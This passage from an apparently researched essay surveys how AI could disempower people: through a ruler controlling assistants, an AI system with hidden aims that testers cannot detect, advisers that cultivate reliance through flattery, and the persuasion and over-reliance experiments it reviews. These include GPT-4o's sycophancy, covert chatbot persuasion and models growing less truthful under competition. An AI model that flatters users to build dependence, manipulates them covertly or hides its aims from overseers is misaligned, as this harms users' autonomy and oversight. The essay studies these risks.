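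Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the paper, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. Many people who pay no income tax can still vote. He thinks people's ability to withhold their work or to rebel matters more. Oil states are also a mixed precedent, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades.

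In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that in gradual scenarios each loss makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the trend. In his view, this overlooks that societies usually argue, organise and fight over a technology that threatens them. People also respond to what they expect, as when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before AI itself had changed much.

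Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would spend their AI profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and that a country which restrained AI would fall behind others. Resistance might fail for these reasons, but Jedlička argues that even failed resistance would change the course of events. Resistance has already begun. Schneier and Sanders wrote in July 2026 that opposition to data centres had become a primary theme in American politics and didn't follow party lines. They also worried that it was distracting people from the growing wealth and influence of AI companies. Even a strong backlash could therefore fail to address the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

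*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the argument pays too little attention to institutions, and that trouble could start well before AI replaces most workers. Public offices rely on complaints taking effort to write. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. They did this without advanced AI, which can now write thousands of different, plausible letters at almost no cost. An office can use AI to sort the letters, but then the sorting system determines who gets heard. This criticism mostly adds to the argument by describing a shorter route to a similar loss, which current AI could already cause.

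Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities) does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They therefore reject a premise behind both the automated dictatorship and the economy that needs nobody. If they are right, people will keep some of their bargaining power because organisations will still need them.

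### How far the comparison with autocracy holds

The table sets each danger against the parts of Guriev and Treisman's model.

| In the political model | A controller uses AI | An AI system has its own aims | Institutions stop needing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | the government or company that controls the assistants | the AI system | nobody |
| Informed minority | officials, journalists, analysts, engineers | researchers who test AI systems | anyone who studies where decisions are made |
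| Public | users and voters | users, and managers who decide what to delegate | everyone who lives by work or votes |
| Budget | money and control over the assistants' answers | ability to spare after doing the job well | what companies and states save by replacing people |
| Hidden fact | how badly the controller governs or serves its users | what the system is aiming at | nothing that anyone has to hide |

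The comparison works well for a controller, who has a reputation to protect and critics to silence. It is weaker for an AI system with its own aims. Citizens eventually find out that a ruler is incompetent from their living standards, as many Hungarians did, but a capable AI system with bad aims could give excellent results for years. To discover those aims, its users would depend almost entirely on the researchers who test such systems, many of whom work for the companies that sell them.

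The model explains very little about institutions that stop needing people. There is no ruler pretending to be competent whom a truthful newspaper could bring down, and everyone could know what was happening and still be unable to stop it. A company that kept its human staff when others did not would lose business, just as a citizen who protested alone would go to prison. This is closer to the models in which people stay home from a protest because they expect everyone else to.

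The process could even remove the reason for ruling by persuasion. In the model, replacing an incompetent ruler is worth βθ̄ − K to each citizen, where K is the cost of a revolt. If automated police raised K as high as βθ̄, revolt would not be worthwhile even for citizens who were certain their ruler was incompetent, and he could stop caring what they believed. If AI also ran the economy, he would have much less to fear from how officers, entrepreneurs and investors react to violence. Informational autocracy might then give way to rule by force, which it had replaced.

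Several researchers doubt that force will become so easy to use. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance only finds people, and that a regime still needs henchmen to deal with them, who can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that a regime trying to predict unrest must trade off false alarms against missed threats. For example, in a city of a million people with 100 real plotters, a system that caught 99% of the plotters but also flagged 1% of everyone else would list about 10,100 people, of whom only 99 were plotters. Arresting everyone on the list would make thousands of new enemies, while a stricter threshold would miss more plotters. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* observes that people in China, the most digitally surveilled population in the world, still protest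 in the streets. These are good objections to claims about what governments can do now, but Lian's would be much weaker if machines could also make the arrests.

Unlike most subjects of a dictator, users of AI can easily leave. The political model leaves out the limit that the threat of losing them places on a controller.

How much alternative assistants limit the controller depends on how different they are. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question that each of them has a 60% chance of getting right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one assistant that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, and moving half of them to a second assistant that makes the same mistakes would not change that. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that a few similarly trained models could have this effect on public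 debate. They accept that competition will push developers towards more varied models for scientific research, but expect less pressure in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where people often prefer a safe and consistent answer.

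## A mathematical model of growing reliance on an adviser

The finance minister who gradually handed her work to an AI adviser could have ignored its advice at any point. Because people can ignore advice, some AI safety researchers have long proposed "boxing" a powerful AI, or letting it answer questions but giving it no way to act on the world itself. But a boxed AI can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models what happens when following such an adviser today makes a person more likely to follow it tomorrow.

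### How reliance builds up

In each round of the model, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance (ε), the share of behaviour that follows the advice, changes from one round to the next like this:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, and Oberman calls sending them "cultivating". They shift to the adviser a fraction η of the decisions the person still makes alone, so reliance grows more slowly as fewer of those decisions remain.

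Suppose someone initially follows the advice a tenth of the time, with η = 0.10 and δ = 0.02. After one round, reliance is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.19. It reaches 0.45 after five rounds and 0.63 after ten, and levels off near 0.83, where the gain in each round equals the loss. If the adviser then stops cultivating reliance, it falls by 2% a round and takes about 34 rounds to halve to 0.42, a level it passed within five rounds on the way up.

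A round could be a question or a day, so these numbers can't be converted into dates. Oberman did not estimate η or δ from data and calls the equation a deliberate caricature. Short studies provide mixed evidence on whether reliance grows at all. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with a flattering AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. But *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an experiment in which five weeks of assigned AI use did not measurably increase self-reported dependency.

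### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can still secure, on average, whatever the adviser says. In his simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth nothing. Alone, they would always choose the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, they get an average of 1 − ε per round, where ε is their reliance on the adviser. That is 0.90 when reliance is 0.10 and 0.37 when it is 0.63.

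The guarantee falls even if the adviser is kind. An adviser that always recommends the hard task does the person no harm, but the person could not resist if the advice changed. Oberman takes this point from Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. He has a separate index of total loss, which credits an adviser for the good it actually does, and by that index the person has lost nothing to the kind adviser.

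More reliance can never raise the guarantee, because a hostile adviser can still do everything it could do at the lower level of reliance, and can also do more. Suppose reliance rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The adviser can give harmful advice in two rounds out of five and, in the others, recommend whatever the person was going to do anyway. The person then follows harmful advice in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of all rounds, the same share as when reliance was 0.2 and the adviser gave harmful advice in every round.

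This argument requires an adviser that can recommend anything the person might do. That is realistic for a chatbot but not for a smoke alarm, which can only warn people to leave. The result also concerns only the worst case, and someone who relies on a good adviser may do much better than they would alone.

### When cultivating pays

The adviser in the model tries only to earn approval in each round, not to gain power. People who already rely on it approve more because they question it less. A cultivating message earns less approval now because it is slightly less useful than the best answer, but it leads to more approval later.

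In Oberman's example, sending a cultivating message loses the adviser 0.1 of approval. The first one raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a fifteen-round session, the first cultivating message would therefore gain about 0.097 over the fourteen remaining rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, so the best strategy is to cultivate in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones.

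The change at sixteen rounds is very small, though, as the example's numbers show when the adviser starts each session with no reliance:

| Length of session | Cultivating messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0 |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 0.11 |
| 50 rounds | 27 | 0.24 |
| no end | 64 | 0.47 |

The adviser's patience matters as much as the length of the session. If the adviser valued each round 1% less than the one before, it would keep cultivating reliance until it reached about 0.90. If it valued each round more than 9% less, it would never start, however long the relationship lasted.

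Real systems differ in how much weight they give to long-term rewards. According to *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026), existing methods of training chatbots by trial and error favour immediate rewards, which the paper treats as a defect to fix. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, which recommends images rather than giving advice, already uses rewards designed to keep people engaged and returning over the long term.

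However, an adviser may not need foresight to cultivate reliance. Oberman assumes that cultivating reliance reduces approval, and he notes that if it doesn't, how far ahead the adviser plans makes no difference. Flattery often pleases people immediately. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. If the same messages also build reliance, an adviser that optimizes only for approval in the current round will send them, and keeping sessions short won't prevent this.

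Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

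### Why a check at launch is not enough

Before launching an adviser, a developer might check that people mostly ignore it and that no single message can change their behaviour much. In Oberman's model, no message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, so every message passes the test, even after reliance has risen to 0.9. Oberman proves that the level of reliance at launch sets no limit on the eventual loss short of losing everything, because a sufficiently patient adviser could exceed any lower limit.

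OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update also looked good, but for the simpler reason that none of them tracked flattery. A test that did could have caught the problem on the first day. The growing reliance that Oberman describes would show up only if someone kept measuring it after launch, and his proof doesn't rule out safeguards that include such measurements.

He considers two kinds of safeguard. One is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't change. A company might, for instance, require its staff to make every fifth decision without the assistant. Reliance could then never exceed 0.8, and in the example with the two tasks a person could always guarantee at least 0.2 per round. But the adviser would still gain by cultivating reliance up to the cap, and a cap doesn't undo what has already happened. Suppose an adviser keeps urging a couple to sell the family farm, which they couldn't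 buy back, and a strict cap keeps the chance that they follow its advice at 5% per round. By the fourteenth round they have more likely than not sold the farm, and by the fiftieth the chance is 92%.

The other safeguard is a reset, which returns reliance to a low level after a set number of rounds. If the sessions between resets are short enough, the adviser no longer benefits from cultivating reliance. However, a reset doesn't bring back the farm, and it doesn't limit how much influence the adviser can gain within a session, which may be a lot if the person arrives trusting it or comes to trust it quickly.

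Resets are also harder than the model implies, because deleting an assistant's memory of a user doesn't remove the user's habit of trusting it. If the company still rewards the assistant for approval in later sessions, the assistant again has an incentive to cultivate the user's reliance. Deleting the memory may still reduce sycophancy. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of context from 38 users and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

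Both safeguards have drawbacks. A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and an assistant that loses its information about the patient every fifteen questions is less useful to a doctor.

### People who think about the advice

The person in the model either obeys the adviser or ignores it, but real people also learn from advice they don't follow. A driver whose phone tells her to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use advice this way can guarantee a result at least as good as the person in his model can, so the model may overstate how much real people lose. This advantage disappears at full reliance, because someone who relies fully on the adviser never acts on their own plan.

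The quality of the advice doesn't affect reliance in the model either. Oberman chose this to get a guarantee that holds however bad the advice is, but in models of trust in automation, quality usually does affect reliance. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006), trust moves step by step towards how capable the machine seems, and people use the machine when they trust it sufficiently more than they trust themselves. Gao and Lee compared their model with data on 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant. As faults in the automatic controls grew worse, more people switched to manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance, although Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit these data.

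If people respond to an AI adviser in the same way, bad advice will limit how much they rely on it, but only where they can see the faults, and a biased account of a ballot measure is harder to notice than burnt orange juice. People may also copy one another. In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), users checked answers less when they saw their peers accepting them unchecked.

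An adviser can plan around people's trust without exploiting it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that cleared a table with a human partner and estimated how much the partner trusted it. It moved plastic bottles first so that the partner would later let it handle a wine glass. When the robot was likely to drop the glass and the partner trusted it too much, sometimes its best plan was to fail with a bottle on purpose so that the partner would step in. Like Oberman's adviser, the robot planned ahead, but it was rewarded for the team's success rather than the partner's approval.

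### Rival advisers

The person in Oberman's model has only one adviser. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that competition between advisers could help a great deal. They imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which aims to make patients well but also favours one company's drugs. None of them fully shares her aims, but the average of their aims matches hers because the biases cancel out. So whenever she is about to choose badly, at least one adviser would benefit from a better choice and has a reason to tell her. Under certain conditions, she does about as well as she would with an adviser whose aims matched hers exactly.

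The biases cancel only if they differ. If every company profits when the doctor relies on AI, no adviser has a reason to warn her about relying on it. The result also holds only if she can judge which advice serves her. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for an audience's approval in sales, elections and social media, and the models' behaviour got worse even when they were instructed to stay truthful. Competition probably gives more protection to people who can recognise good advice than to those who choose whichever adviser they like most.

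### Changing wants, lost skill and habit

Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. His measure of power compares what a person can secure with what they originally valued. If the adviser led them to prefer the easy task, they would choose it freely even with reliance at zero.

He also assumes that people could always do as well alone as they did at the start. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop this assumption. In their model, people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, and their skill grows with practice and decays without it. Eventually, people either become fully skilled and stop delegating, or delegate everything and lose the skill. With the model's standard settings, someone who starts out exactly as good as the AI ends up skilled if they initially delegate less than a third of their tasks, and unskilled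 if they delegate more.

A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely, because people must become more skilled before working alone looks worthwhile. Their results may improve at first and only later fall below what they would have achieved without AI. This can happen even if the adviser does nothing to encourage reliance, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore the lost skill. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to people's actual behaviour either.

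*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) describes a similar fork in an economic model of addiction. A consumer's past consumption builds up a stock that fades over time, much as reliance does, and small differences at the start can lead to either abstinence or heavy use. But this consumer foresees these effects and chooses accordingly, and the people most at risk of harmful addictions are those who care least about the future. In Oberman's model, the adviser does the planning, and the danger comes instead from how much weight the adviser gives to the future.

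People may have more foresight than Oberman assumes. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that much of the earlier evidence for Becker and Murphy's theory was fragile, but also that smokers cut down after a state passed a cigarette tax increase and before it took effect. Someone who expects to become dependent on an assistant could likewise decide early to keep doing some things without it.

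## Experiments on how well AI persuades

An adviser that people rely on has power over them only if its messages change what they think or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading AI models against people who persuade others for sport or for a living.

In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

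Prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers gave most of the human persuaders good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the positions that everyone would argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

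| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. The most persuasive individual human in the first two experiments, a coached debater, shifted them by an estimated 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

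### More claims, faster

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

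This is strong evidence that volume matters, though it is less clear that the claims themselves persuade people. Coached debaters made 54% more claims than before, but their small improvement could easily be due to chance. That may be because the increase amounted to fewer than two extra claims per conversation. The chat software also put people at some disadvantage, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

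Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to changes in opinion as accurate ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. If the public can't tell which claims are false, an informed minority has to check them.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

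### What makes a model persuasive

The researchers had told their models to rely on information because of an earlier, much larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They varied the models' size, training and instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

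| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| a later version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different further training | 3.5 |
| instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
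| tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

A controller doesn't need the largest model to persuade people. Choosing among drafts made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9.

Tailoring mattered surprisingly little, given how much people worry about AI that exploits personal data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the larger study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

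Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a model combining all the methods would shift opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, but would also make more errors. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". He suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

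This should slightly help anyone trying to catch a controller, because an assistant tuned for persuasion will probably make more false statements, which outsiders can check. But a controller willing to accept a smaller persuasive effect could avoid this risk by selecting only true statements.

### Candidates in real elections

Chatbots have shifted opinions about presidential candidates, which ought to be harder to move than opinions about policy. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by Hause Lin, Rand and others during three national elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.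 The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The American effects were probably smaller because most voters had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the effect remained a month later.

These chatbots also relied on facts, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. The researchers had told the models to be truthful and nobody had asked for this difference, so voters may get less reliable information about one side even if whoever controls the chatbots doesn't intend it.

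### The same ability can correct errors

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a study in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which are supposed to be especially resistant to evidence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials of AI dialogues that found an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ).

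Participants who took the AI for a human expert also came to doubt the theories, so it was probably the arguments that persuaded them, not a belief that computers are objective. But Costello and others have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. So whether an assistant corrects errors or spreads them depends heavily on what its controller wants.

### From opinions to actions

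People who agree with a chatbot may not act on that agreement. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Those who wanted to sign had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something neutral.

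The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign the petition. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already supported it. A government that uses AI to get its supporters to the polls might therefore benefit considerably without changing anyone's mind, and a study that measured only opinions would not detect this effect.

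AI had a similar effect on donations. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human experts, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. A conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had been fundraising for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither group's donations from a new £1 bonus were detectably higher than the control group's. These were small actions, and the results don't show that AI could persuade people to take larger ones as easily.

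### Suggestions instead of arguments

AI can also change opinions without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

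To study how AI suggestions influence writers, Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had written with AI and traced the ideas in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of writing and replaced some of the work of coming up with ideas. The writers did not notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

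This is close to the hidden influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call manipulation, though it also works through convenience. A tired employee who accepts a suggested sentence because it is good enough isn't weighing an argument. The sceptics' objection that people avoid political conversations is weaker here, because people use writing assistants for ordinary work. But the subject still has to come up in that work, and a survey taken soon after writing can't show whether the new opinion lasted.

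### When nobody pays people to listen

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid participants to discuss a subject the researchers had picked. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a message must reach people before they can accept it, and that most studies of AI persuasion test only whether they accept it.

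Velez and colleagues tested both covert and open persuasion. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and most of the other features of a commercial assistant, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), or regular cash payments to everyone. The instructions limited it to brief arguments, made only when a conversation about something like jobs or taxes offered a natural opening. The other participants used the chatbot without these instructions, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

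Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for payments of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the hidden arguments and by 21 after the open conversation.

The chatbot had few openings to bring up UBI. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. But rarity can't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than others. A couple of sentences in a conversation about something else seem to persuade people far less than a whole conversation on the subject.

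People who had received the hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they had used it as much as everyone else.

This is the best evidence against the fear that companies could quietly change a population's opinions, and it seriously weakens estimates that multiply the effect of one paid conversation by the number of people who use AI. But the instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. They also tested an assistant that brings up a subject itself, not one that slants its answers to users' questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, while 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues. At the 5.75% rate, someone who has ten conversations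 a week would have about 30 a year that touch on those broader subjects.

### Why campaigns move so few votes

Decades of research on election campaigns support the sceptics. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts people's votes by less than one percentage point. If professionals with large budgets can do no better, it is reasonable to doubt that a chatbot would.

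But advertisements also seem persuasive when people have to watch them. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 participants in total. The first compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. Each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and more than half of the effect on a broader measure remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, real campaign advertisements did about as well as the chatbot. So the small effects of real campaigns don't show that their messages are weak. Much of the gap probably arises because voters ignore the messages or have already made up their minds about the candidates.

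Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter to talk to it, compared with $100 by traditional methods. They thought traditional methods were still much easier to scale. If people already open a company's assistant every day, the company doesn't have to buy their attention. But it would still face the problem Velez and colleagues found, that most of that attention is on other things.

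### Distrust and warnings

People discount a source they think is partisan, so a slanted assistant might lose influence once it had a reputation for bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that trade deficits make a country poorer. A short conversation with ChatGPT weakened the belief considerably. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. They argued back more, and the conversation changed their beliefs 28% less.

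A warning that doesn't mention parties may work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the AI's effect on participants' opinions by about 48%. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

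So distrust protects people only partly. In these experiments, at least half of the effect remained when people read a warning just before the conversation. Participants in the election experiments also knew, according to Nature Asia, that the AI would try to persuade them, and they still changed their minds. A controller has no reason to issue such a warning, and someone who read one months ago may not think of it when asking about a tax reform.

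### Will rival persuaders cancel out?

If every party has a persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, as rival advertising often seems to. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) provides a little evidence for this. In that study, 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, but only 31% did after talking to a balanced one. The study had just 83 participants in three groups, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

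However, equal effort may not produce equal results. In the American election experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if both sides depend on the same few models, the companies that build them gain power because they can decide which positions the models will argue for.

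Rival persuaders can cancel each other out only if they reach the same people. A voter in a competitive election may hear from both sides, but a government that controls the main AI assistants could keep its critics off them, much as Montesinos kept critics off Peru's largest television channels. The relevant figure would then be the effect of one side alone, which most of these experiments measured.

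### What no experiment has tested

No experiment has tested what happens when most of a population relies for years on one assistant that it trusts. In the studies described here, the longest exposure was eight weeks, and participants had used that chatbot for only a month beforehand. The ten-month follow-up measured how much of the effect of conversations with strangers remained.

The effects of repeated conversations might add up. Ten conversations would move a person by 19 points if each added a lasting 1.9, but they might do little more than one if the later ones mostly repeated earlier arguments. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no sign that the effect was growing, but their participants heard so little about UBI that growth would have been hard to detect.

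The effect of trust is also largely untested. The participants who trusted the chatbot most before the hidden arguments began seemed to be persuaded somewhat more than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years, and found it right about his medication and his taxes, may respond quite differently from these participants, either by believing it more readily or by noticing sooner when its tone changes.

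Most of the experiments also measure how far AI can move people towards a position, not what happens when an assistant leaves something out, as the teacher's television news did. To measure the effect of an omission, researchers would have to find out what people would have believed if they had been told what was left out.

Finally, experiments that assign individuals at random leave the rest of society unchanged. Participants still hear from relatives, colleagues and newspapers that the chatbot did not influence, and any of these may correct what it told them. If almost everyone used the same assistant, the people around a user would have heard the same account, so a small bias might be harder to correct than these studies imply. Researchers could instead compare whole towns or regions, as the NTV study did, but only if some did not yet have the assistant.

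## Experiments on reliance, deference and lost skill

In most of the persuasion experiments, an AI argued for something. The man who stopped checking his assistant's tax advice handed over the judgment without being persuaded, because it saved effort. Checking less could then give him less practice and make it harder to take the judgment back, even if nobody planned it. Oberman's equation represents this whole process as one number that rises and falls. Experimenters have mostly tested the steps separately, and they know far more about whether people check than about how hard it is for them to take the judgment back.

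People may hand over a task even when they know the drawbacks. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half, chosen at random, worked with an AI agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced better code sooner, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. They accepted all the agent's changes with one click about half the time, and accepted them file by file only about 14% of the time.

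These students recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent to the chatbot, though most liked the idea of switching between the two. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". However, the students were building a toy game for course credit and did not know they would be asked questions afterwards, so they had little reason to study the code.

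### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers have to plant wrong answers to find out how often people accept them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

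In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

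The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. If access to the chatbot made no difference on those puzzles, its wrong answers lowered scores by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

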